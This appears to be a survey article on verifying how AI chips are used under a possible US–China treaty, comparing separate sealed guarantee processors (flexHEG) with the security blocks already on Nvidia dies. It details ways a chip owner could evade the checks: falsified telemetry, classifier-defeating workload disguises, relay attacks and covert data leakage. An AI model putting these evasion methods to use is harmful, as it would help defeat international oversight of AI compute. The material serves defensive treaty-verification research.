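# Separate sealed guarantee modules and on-die security blocks for verifying the use of AI chips

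## What the two placements are and what a treaty verifier needs

Verifying AI chip use means proving to an outsider what a data center's chips have computed, without revealing the models and data involved. The chips are accelerators, meaning GPUs, TPUs and similar processors designed for AI work, with their attached memory. Training a leading model takes thousands of them for weeks. A treaty that limited such training would need a way to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one on identical hardware.

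The proof could come from hardware in two main places. One is a guarantee module, built around a guarantee processor, a small computer that observes an accelerator, checks its use against agreed rules and signs the result. The processor and accelerator are made separately and sit together in a sealed enclosure. The other place is the accelerator's own silicon, where the vendor can build an on-die security block next to the computing circuits. Vendors already ship such blocks for commercial reasons. A security chiplet is an intermediate option, a small separate piece of silicon inside the accelerator's package.

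In September 2026 China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would be harder for each side to trust the other to observe a limit on AI development, because each would be giving up something its rival might secretly keep. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

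The usual names for the two parties, prover and verifier, come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The prover holds the chips and wants to show compliance, and the verifier wants to be convinced. A neutral inspector trusted by both could check compliance and report only the conclusion, but in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers would accept anyone in that role, and they propose using hardware instead.

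The verifier then has to decide whether to trust whoever makes the hardware. Suppose a Chinese verifier receives a compliance report from a data center in Virginia, signed by a security block that Nvidia designed. Because Nvidia is subject to American law, the verifier has no particular reason to believe the signature. An American verifier would have the same trouble with Huawei accelerators in a Chinese data center. In a footnote, Shavit raised the possibility that the chipmaker and the prover might collude on firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging.

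### From the die to the cluster

An accelerator sits inside several layers of equipment, and checking logic could go into any of them. The table uses Nvidia's NVL72, a Blackwell-generation rack design, as its example and follows the description in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

| Level | What it contains | Where checking logic could sit |
|---|---|---|
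| Die | The piece of silicon with the computing circuits | An on-die security block, or new firmware for the small processors that already manage the chip |
| Package | The die and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory dies that hold model weights and working data | A security chiplet, or a processor inside the memory stacks |
| Board | Two GPUs, a CPU and two network interface controllers (NICs), which link the board to the data-center network | A guarantee processor in place of the NIC, with a sealed enclosure around the board |
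| Server tray | Two boards | A plug-in card, or a replacement for the server-management module |
| Rack | 72 GPUs and nine switches for the fast links between them | A larger enclosure around many accelerators |
| Cluster | Many racks on a shared network | Network switches, plus seals and cameras for the building |

Data rates fall with distance from the die. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over the links to neighboring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection toward the wider network. Logic close to the die can observe nearly everything, but it must keep up with far more data and fit into very little space. Logic at the NIC has an easier task but can observe only what leaves the board, unless it also reads the accelerator's memory from outside. Those readings pass through other components,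 so a skilled attacker could falsify them on the way. One remedy is an interlock, a guarantee component on the only path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator.

A verifier can also check how a cluster is wired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers hardware-enabled ways to confirm a cluster's configuration and, if regulations call for it, to limit how many accelerators an owner can connect.

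The logic's location on the board does not determine who controls it. Petrie and Aarne also consider putting a guarantee processor on the accelerator die as a self-contained block with a published design, which would provide some of the openness of a separate module. The placements differ more clearly in that on-die logic needs the vendor's cooperation to design, manufacture and update, while a separate module may not.

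### Keys, boot and attestation

To rely on any report from a chip, a verifier has to accept the chip's root of trust without a further check. The root of trust consists of the circuits that guard the chip's keys and a small amount of code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the hardware. When the chip powers on, this code runs first and checks the digital signature on the next layer of code, the firmware. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and can check the layer above it in the same way. This process is called secure boot. Many devices also have rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that stops an owner from going back to older firmware with a known flaw.

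A private key makes signatures, and the matching public key can only check them. The chip holds the public key, so whoever holds the private key decides what the chip will run. On a commercial accelerator, that is the vendor. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed splitting this power for a guarantee processor, so that new firmware would need signatures from an agreed number of authorized parties (*k* out of *n*). These parties could be states.

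Attestation uses another private key, unique to each device and meant never to leave it. The device computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with this key. The verifier compares the fingerprint with those of approved software and checks a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine device. The signature shows only that something holding the key signed the fingerprint, so a prover who extracts the key in a laboratory can sign false fingerprints on an ordinary computer. This is why these proposals so often discuss physical protection.

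Confidential computing combines these parts. The hardware isolates a workload in a protected area, prevents the machine's operator from reading its contents, and attests to the code inside. Cloud companies sell this to customers who don't want to have to trust them. Under a treaty, the customer and the operator may be on the same side and both welcome a failure of the mechanism, while the party that depends on it is in another country.

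Attestation can show that a particular job ran as described, but an owner can run another job without it. Petrie and colleagues address this gap with what they call compute accounting, in which each guarantee processor issues signed receipts for its accelerator's work and idle time. If the receipts add up to the full capacity of the data center, and none of the work contributed to a forbidden training run, then no capacity was left for one. The method only works if the verifier has a complete list of the accelerators and every one of them reports.

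### Covert and overt cheating

Shavit assumed that the prover is a covert adversary, one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. An overt adversary, which is willing to break them openly, calls for different hardware.

Against a covert adversary, tamper-evident protection may be enough. It leaves signs of interference that an inspector or a remote check can find later. Seals and cameras are the simple versions. The inspector need not examine every chip either. If a fraction *q* of the fleet carries some trace of a forbidden run, either a logged record or damage from an attempt to suppress one, then a random sample of *n* chips misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Catching at least one with probability *p* therefore takes

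*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

Shavit applied this to a run of about 10²⁵ operations spread over a year. The run would occupy 314 H100s, so in a fleet of 100,000 chips *q* is about 0.3 percent, after a small allowance for chips that happened not to log anything. A 90 percent chance of detection requires 771 inspections a year. Bigger runs are easier to catch. A projected run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations would require only 58 inspections a year in a fleet of ten million chips. These figures assume that inspectors recognize tampering when they see it, and a state with good laboratories will work on making tampering hard to recognize.

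An overt adversary can expel the inspectors. Sampling is then useless, and only the hardware can enforce the agreement from then on. The hardware therefore needs tamper-responsive protection, which detects interference and immediately erases keys or disables the chip. One common sensor is a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it. The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when the machine is unplugged. Petrie and Aarne also describe an intermediate option, a physically unclonable function, in which the device derives its secret key from measurements of the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure corrupts the key, and this works without a battery, but deriving the key can take seconds and some attacks are faster.

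Proving past use is a smaller task than enforcement. It needs a trustworthy reading of what the accelerator did, a protected key and a fair chance of finding tampering afterwards. Enforcement also needs the power to stop the accelerator and a seal that can withstand open attack by thousands of experts, the scenario Petrie and Aarne describe. It is also harder to get states to accept, because a device that can switch off a rival's accelerators could be used for sabotage. Petrie and colleagues note that a verification-only device would give other states no coercive power they did not already have.

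A covert violator may need to compromise only one device to steal a secret model, but hiding a large training run means compromising many. Each additional device gives inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers another chance to notice.

### How the proposals developed

Shavit's 2023 scheme used the accelerator itself, whose firmware would save snapshots of the model weights in memory at random moments and store a fingerprint of each. The prover would later have to produce a training record that accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would check a sample of chips for tampering, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

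Two reports from January 2024 focused on logic on the chip, mainly for export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without current firmware and, where required, a current license. CNAS recommended making devices tamper-evident first and working toward tamper-proofing in later generations. In the other report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation noted that the H100 already contains counters for operations and data traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates using such counters as the cheapest option and the weakest against an adversary, because they exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

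The separate processor was first proposed in August 2024 under the name flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set two requirements. Even sophisticated tampering should provide no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the accelerator working, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo suggested that flexHEG might remove the need for chip registries and human inspections altogether. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues, dated 23 August, gave a more detailed design, in which an open-source processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure contains both.

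By April 2025 the same group had moved away from part of this position. Their three-part report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, treats verification without enforcement as a serious alternative. In it, Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions will probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations, because nobody could justify complete trust in a device before wide use had tested it. The technical part covers both integrated and retrofitted hardware, and Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the treaty uses in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Ansari, approaching the problem from engineering, arrives at a similar standard of tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

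### Four questions, and the evidence for them

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design requirements. For choosing between placements, most of them reduce to four questions.

- Auditability: can experts from a distrustful state establish what the checking logic does, and that the manufactured part matches the published design?
- Bypass: can the prover use an accelerator while its verification logic is absent, disconnected or misinformed?
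- Performance: how much speed, power and money does the checking cost? Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate 1 to 2 percent in added cost in typical cases, 5 percent to satisfy regulation, and 20 percent with high-level political support.
- Retrofitting: can the logic reach accelerators that already exist, of several makes, at short notice?

Petrie and Aarne expect integrated hardware to offer the best security and access to data, but they also expect deep integration to make outside audits harder. Integrated hardware also cannot help with chips already in service.

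The evidence is uneven. Most of the literature on guarantee modules consists of design proposals, which can reveal a contradiction or a missing part but cannot show that a module works when installed around a chip that gives off a kilowatt of heat. Shipped products prove that a vendor can manufacture a function in volume, but they were built to resist commercial threats, and CNAS warns that such features do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Threat analysis can identify ways around a mechanism but does not measure how often attackers would succeed.

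A successful attack experiment proves that the attack is possible on that device with that equipment, but a failed one may only mean that the testers had less time or money than a state would. Enclosure tests have the same weakness, and a result from a small cryptographic device may not apply to a hot, liquid-cooled server. Measurements of speed and power are the most reliable numbers available, but each applies to only one configuration and one workload. Forecasts of deployment dates are expert judgments that depend heavily on whether the accelerator vendors choose to help.

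## Design proposals: a separate guarantee processor beside the accelerator

The most detailed design for a separate module is the flexHEG system in the technical report by Petrie and Aarne. They want the guarantee processor and the enclosure to function separately, partly because different parties may need to design and manufacture them.

In principle, a developer could show that a training run obeyed a rule by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. This would need no new hardware, but IFP, a Washington think tank, considers that such proofs still require far too much computation for AI workloads. A guarantee processor provides a signature in place of the proof and keeps the details of the workload on the device.

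### What the processor must be able to do

The processor has to run general-purpose programs because nobody can predict which rules a treaty will contain. It also needs a clock that the owner cannot adjust, a source of unpredictable random numbers, secure boot with rollback protection, and storage for months of logs. Its cryptography must not leak keys through timing or power use, and should preferably resist quantum computers. The processor also needs defenses against attackers who disturb its supply voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, to make it accept false firmware.

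In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, proposed a device that both its owner and the governing authority could trust. Owners should be able to trust it never to leak or alter their data, whatever firmware it receives later. The authority should be able to trust it to block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. Dalrymple also wanted every core function to work in a data center with no outgoing connection, where new rules arrive over a one-way link.

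Computing power is the hardest requirement to meet with a small, simple chip. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to double-check the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the repeated computing unit of an Nvidia GPU. They count 192 of these on a Blackwell chip, so the processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, though they say less could be workable. Even for the older H100, which they say performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, 1/192 is roughly 10¹³ operations per second. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that they suggest as a starting point, handles keys and boot checks and is far slower than that. A real module would probably need a larger arithmetic unit next to its trusted core, and auditors would have to examine both.

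### What it can observe

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data about an accelerator's work. None of them is both detailed and hard to fake.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How a prover could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of HBM | The model's architecture, and snapshots of its weights for a later audit | Alter the readings on their way out through other components |
| Instructions | The kernels, or small programs, sent to the accelerator | Modify the accelerator so that it runs something else |
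| Network traffic | How accelerators share a job, and how many take part | Send data over a link that the processor does not observe |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory accesses, use of the links | Change the firmware or software that reports them |
| Power draw | The broad type of workload | Rewire the power supply, or run extra work to change the pattern |

Power is the hardest of these sources to falsify without physical modification, but it is the least specific. Combining sources helps because a cheater would have to keep them all consistent.

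The coarse signals are quite informative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier that separated AI training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then tried to defeat it over five rounds with 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the clock, mixing training with inference, or imitating cryptocurrency mining.

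Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of the training data, to simulate a disguise the verifier has never encountered. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent when they included disguises designed by studying earlier classifiers. Accuracy was below 90 percent for five families, and as low as 43 percent for one. A state could concentrate on the disguises that work best, so the low figures matter more than the average. The largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier training run uses, although the multi-GPU disguises were the easiest to detect.

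All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari state that an operator who owns the hardware must be unable to alter the counters or supply fake ones, and that software alone cannot ensure this. Weaknesses in Nvidia's software libraries or the operating system could let an evader insert false readings, according to the plan for a follow-up in Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. The project will therefore put thermal, magnetic, current and sound sensors around a rig of six GPUs. A guarantee module could contain similar sensors, which would not require help from the accelerator's vendor.

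Outside sensors cannot establish that the accelerator ran exactly the kernels it received. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a way to check kernels against reference patterns of side-channel signals. Its more accurate version builds small checks into the GPU's pipeline, which only the vendor could add, and increases running time by 4.6 percent on average.

### Where a separate module could sit

The least disruptive place for a guarantee processor is an empty slot for PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. Each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, some of which may be free. From one of these slots, a guarantee processor could read the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through direct memory access, which Nvidia supports and which bypasses the main processor. However, the prover could falsify the data in transit, and as of April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing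 mode blocked such reads by outside devices. Making that mode compatible with these reads might require Nvidia's help.

Another candidate is the server management module, or DC-SCM (Datacenter Secure Control Module). This small board monitors and manages the server and already has access to data such as power use. It plugs in through a largely standard interface, so operators can replace it without replacing the motherboard. A substitute is also easier to introduce here than in the network hardware, because the accelerator's speed depends less on this module. Like the PCIe card, though, it sits outside the main flow of data, so a prover could show it false readings and keep working.

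Petrie and Aarne favor the NIC. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already contains programmable processors and encryption circuits and moves up to 800 gigabits per second. Like a PCIe card, a NIC can read HBM, but it also observes network traffic directly. Amazon provides a commercial precedent, since it installs its own NICs in its NVL72 systems and already uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. However, large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around their existing NICs, and replacing these would be costly.

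### The interlock

The NIC is attractive because it could serve as an interlock, a point where the guarantee processor can record or block anything that enters or leaves the accelerator. The verifier then needs to know little about the accelerator's internal circuits, and the vendor need not disclose them. The design is also easier to move to another make of accelerator.

In the first flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, instructions would have to go through the compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. The later design also covers data. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to give the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the data path and control over the encryption keys, so that faster, more complicated circuits could do the rest of the networking. An interlock still has to keep pace with the traffic, so it may need an upgrade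 with each new generation of accelerators, while a passive sensor would not.

The black-box argument holds only if every path out of the enclosure is guarded, and the NIC is not necessarily the only one. In an NVL72, the GPUs exchange most of their data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, which runs to separate switches and bypasses the NIC. Stored weights and internet traffic arrive over another network. If the enclosure surrounds a single board, data can leave unobserved over the NVLink cables. A rack-sized enclosure would contain those cables, but the verifier could no longer see how the 72 GPUs divide their work. The alternative is to guard the NVLink ports as well, which means handling several times more data.

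### Forming an encrypted cluster

Each accelerator in a large training run may seem, on its own, to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore have to establish which devices are working together. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure that does this by controlling the encryption keys:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each device.
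2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the recipients of its own data.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys, either from an outside governance system that first approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
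6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and, if the rules require it, checks that the connection has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

An accelerator outside the declared group never receives a session key, so it can't read the group's traffic. The verifier can therefore confirm or limit the size of a cluster. If step 3 used an outside governance system, an operator would have to report every cluster before starting work. The local table avoids that, but somebody has to vouch for it. Today the accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply the table. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that others can compare them.

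The procedure gives each sender a single session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many places. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can therefore read and forge the sender's messages. Occasionally signing past messages with the sender's private key would expose forgeries. Some network switches also do arithmetic on data in transit, and they would need their own guarantee processors to decrypt the data first.

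For an interlock too slow to encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne propose attaching real authentication codes to only a secret, random selection of data blocks. The rest carry fake codes that look the same from outside. Someone who changes many blocks will probably get caught, but anyone on the network can read the data.

### Checking a declared computation

Knowing which accelerators work together does not reveal what they compute. Petrie and Aarne consider having people audit detailed logs, running a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, and allowing developers to use the hardware only through a restricted set of programming tools. They recommend ambitious research into an approach where developers declare their computations and the guarantee processor checks each declaration.

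The declaration is a compute graph, a record of every operation and its input data. A developer can submit the whole graph in advance if the steps don't depend on the data. Many current models use different parts of the network for different words, so their graphs are determined only as the program runs. For these, the software declares each operation as it happens. Dalrymple drew a similar distinction for whole clusters, between verifying the complete plan in advance and attaching a history to each piece of data as it moves.

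The guarantee processor then checks whether the declared operations took place by recomputing a random sample of the output values from the inputs and comparing the answers. The odds of detecting a false value follow the same formula as in Shavit's chip inspections. If one value in a thousand is false, about 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Checking a sample of the results takes much less computation than the original work. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, while recomputing one entry of the product takes about 20,000. Recomputing 3,000 entries would take 6 × 10⁷ operations, or 0.003 percent of the original total. This fits Petrie and Aarne's remark that a processor with less than 1/192 of a Blackwell's power might be enough. Reading the inputs from memory could be the tighter limit, because each entry requires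 a full row and a full column.

Because the guarantee processor checks only some values, however, a device inserted between it and the accelerator could wait for a request, compute only the requested values, and return correct answers about a job that never ran. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to commit to its full output, for example by sending a fingerprint of it, before it has any information about which values the processor will check. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to fake a whole compute graph if the memory readings were false but the network traffic was genuine. They also ask whether placing the processor on the HBM or the accelerator chip would significantly improve the defense.

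Rounding also complicates the check, because accelerators add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the last digits. Even an honest prover's result may therefore not match the recomputed one exactly. The check must either reproduce the accelerator's order of operations or tolerate small differences, in which a prover could hide information.

The records also grow quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run 10 kernels per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records per second, which is too much for every guarantee processor to keep a full copy. The processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves or reduce the records to a few totals.

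### Counting operations across accelerators

One useful total is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, used to produce a model. Laws and treaty proposals use it as a rough measure of capability. A developer could try to evade a limit by presenting one large run as several unrelated smaller ones. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose counting every operation that could have influenced a piece of data, wherever it took place.

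At the start, each accelerator is switched off for long enough to clear its memory, and its interlock begins a new session with a count of zero. The interlock keeps a separate figure for every accelerator whose work has reached it, directly or through others. Whenever it sends data, it sends this log first. The recipient compares the two logs and keeps the higher figure for each source. In symbols, when accelerator *j* receives data from accelerator *i*, it sets

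*L*ⱼ(*s*) = max(*L*ⱼ(*s*), *L*ᵢ(*s*)) for every source *s*,

and the total behind its data is the sum of *L*ⱼ(*s*) over all sources.

The table extends a two-accelerator example from Petrie and Aarne to three accelerators, A, B and C. Its last column shows what would happen if each accelerator kept only one running total and added the sender's total to its own.

| Event | Log afterwards | Total from the log | Single running total |
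|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOPs | A's log: A 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| B sends the same result to C, which has already performed 500 | C's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, C 500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| A performs 400 more and sends the result to C | C's log: A 2,400, B 1,000, C 500 | 3,900 | 8,900 |

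The three accelerators performed 3,900 FLOPs in total. A single running total more than doubles this because it counts A's first 2,000 operations again each time data returns by another route. The separate logs avoid this error because an accelerator's own count can only rise, so the higher of two figures for the same accelerator already includes the lower one. At about 30 bytes per source, a log covering a million accelerators would take up around 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, and intermediate devices could merge entries if necessary.

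A developer could save a half-trained model, bring it back into the cluster as supposedly new data, and restart the count at zero. The interlock therefore records a fingerprint of data arriving from outside the cluster. Before accepting a large amount, it could require an auditor's signed statement that the data came from people, or proof that the data had existed for some minimum time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if the rules stopped each run at 10²⁶ FLOPs and delayed outside data by three months, a developer who tried to reach 10²⁷ by restarting would need at least 30 months.

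Two weaknesses remain. Work that leads to no message, such as a discarded attempt at producing training data, may not appear in the total. More seriously, each interlock still depends on counters, kernels or power use to determine how many operations its own accelerator performed. The logs prevent double counting between devices, but they can't correct a false figure from one of them.

### Changing the rules

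These checks all run as software, so requiring *k* of *n* signatures on new firmware protects all of them. The guarantee processor computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, then goes through the attached signatures, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates and verifying the rest. It installs the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

The choice of *k* determines who can block a change as well as who can make one. Suppose two rival blocs hold three keys each, a neutral state holds a seventh, and updates need five signatures. Neither bloc can change the rules with only the neutral state's help. But the holders of any three keys can block an update, so one bloc could block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, such as a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of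 signers, which probably needs the highest threshold.

If the device only verifies past use, owners can install updates when they like, because each signed report identifies the rules the device applied. Enforcing rules requires a way to make owners update. The processor could regularly require a new license that specifies a minimum firmware version, and block the accelerator without one. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a new license every three months. Dalrymple wanted new policies to take effect as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

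Owners may fear that the signers will use updates to impose ever tighter restrictions. The designers address this with a minimal set of rules to which a device can always return. But if someone finds a security flaw in this permanent fallback, no one can repair the flaw without the owner's consent.

### Trusting a single processor

Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than logic spread over many components, but is also a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. They warn that extra processors could also increase the risk that one compromised part sabotages the accelerator.

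*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. Taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world would give the verifier a fingerprint of all the traffic. The verifier could later pick fingerprints and require the prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier. Each side would supply some of the equipment and observe what the other side's equipment sends through optical splitters, which have no processor. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers. The paper's argument against relying on a jointly trusted processor draws on a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found no single technique sufficient to verify a chip against a highly capable adversary.

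The taps make it harder to remove the results of a secret computation from the building, but they don't reveal the computation itself, and inspectors have to make sure that no other channel exists. Data can leak even through the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits per second in small variations in its models' answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An interlock around each accelerator would face the same problem if it checked only what passed through it. The two designs could be used together, so that taps at the building's edge would limit the damage if a guarantee processor had a backdoor.

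### The case for moving it onto the die

Petrie and Aarne concede that integrated hardware would offer the best security and access to data, for two main reasons. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to alter. A guarantee processor on the die is also made in the same step as the computing circuits, so nobody can divert accelerators from the factory before the processor is added. Suitable processors already exist on the die. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management cores on each GPU, and some of these have full access to the chip, including its memory controllers.

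According to Dalrymple's talk, the processor that runs the compliance rules does not have to be on a separate die, and the original design put it on one only because the team expected to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia chip.

The flexHEG proposal argues for a separate processor because outsiders can build it without the vendor, inspect it without access to the vendor's secrets, and attach it to existing accelerators. It doesn't claim that a separate processor observes more or resists attack better. If vendors opened a self-contained on-die block to foreign auditors, the first two advantages would shrink, and the main one left would be retrofitting.

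### What people have built

The August 2024 memo set a goal of having compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues from the same month mentioned a proof of concept already being built from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software, for under $5,000 per unit, most of it spent on the AI processor. The builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. An entry in the PL Network directory describes a team that has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but it gives no test results. On enclosures, a hiring post by jonathan h describes TamperSec as a company developing physical protection for AI hardware.

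Classification has the most experimental support of the checking methods. That support comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who ran it as ordinary software without a protected processor. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their gateway hardware, but they have simulated part of the gateway in Python at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

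The interlock, the encrypted cluster procedure, the recomputation checks and the distributed FLOP log remain paper designs, although commercial NICs supply some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate in their roadmap that designing an open guarantee processor for use in a NIC would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that creating a language for compute graphs and a system to check them would take about 20. They estimate that the whole program would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their main uncertainty is how easily the system would fit current hardware and frontier workloads at short notice. The existing prototypes do little to resolve this because they measure power from outside, which does not require a place on the accelerator's data path.

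## Shipped products: the security blocks already on accelerator dies

Guarantee modules exist mostly as designs, while on-die security blocks are in mass production. Nvidia has built one into its main data-center accelerators since the H100, the first of its Hopper generation. In 2026 it announced full production of its latest system, Vera Rubin.

### Nvidia's security processors

Nvidia traces these security blocks back to the Volta-generation V100 accelerator, which authenticated its own boot firmware. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against fault injection attacks, such as disturbing the voltage during a signature check. Hopper added the on-die root of trust and measured boot, in which the chip records fingerprints of its code as it starts up.

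Nvidia publishes little about how the parts work together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the H100's design by modifying the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, recording its exchanges with the chip, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They describe three small control processors, all of which use the open RISC-V instruction set:

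- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip and negotiates encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) has sole access to the chip's permanent identity key. It also verifies or decrypts incoming data and erases memory that a user has finished with.

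This division of labor is partly inferred. According to a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, the FSP handles attestation, but the patents describe it as a function of SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved the function between generations. The firmware on these processors is not open, although their instruction set is.

The chip also contains copy engines, circuits that move data in and out of memory. In confidential computing mode, they encrypt data leaving the protected part of the GPU's memory and decrypt data entering it. A treaty designer would want an interlock in much the same position, although Nvidia designed these circuits to hide data from outsiders rather than to account for it.

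A firewall blocks the host computer from most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register addresses on an H100, about 8 percent returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 addresses did in confidential mode. They could not determine why those 1,042 had to stay readable, because Nvidia has not documented what most of its registers do.

On some boards, secure boot begins off the die, in a separate Microchip controller called the CEC1736. The controller checks the FSP's firmware, and then the FSP's own permanent code checks it again.

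### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia's confidential computing also depends on the CPU. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer whose memory the operator can't read. This requires a suitable Intel or AMD processor. The GPU becomes an extension of the virtual machine.

Each generation of Nvidia hardware has protected more of the system. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that eight Hopper GPUs can serve one virtual machine, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the links between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer this protection for a whole rack.

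In its release notes, Nvidia also lists support for the feature on the H800 and H20, versions of Hopper that it designed for sale to China under US export rules. Some accelerators in Chinese data centers therefore already contain these blocks.

Protection for a whole rack could help a treaty verifier establish which accelerators are working together. But joining separate parts into one trusted system is still difficult. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, list it among the industry's open problems because of relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a machine passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns that device's answer as its own. A prover could use a compliant GPU this way to answer for one doing forbidden work.

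### AMD, Google, Amazon and Graphcore

AMD's Helios rack competes with Nvidia's at the same scale. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD prefers open standards such as Ultra Accelerator Link, which connects accelerators. That comparison does not show where an AMD accelerator's root of trust is or whether the accelerator signs its own evidence. The open standards could help outside designers, who would find it easier to build an interlock for a published link than for NVLink.

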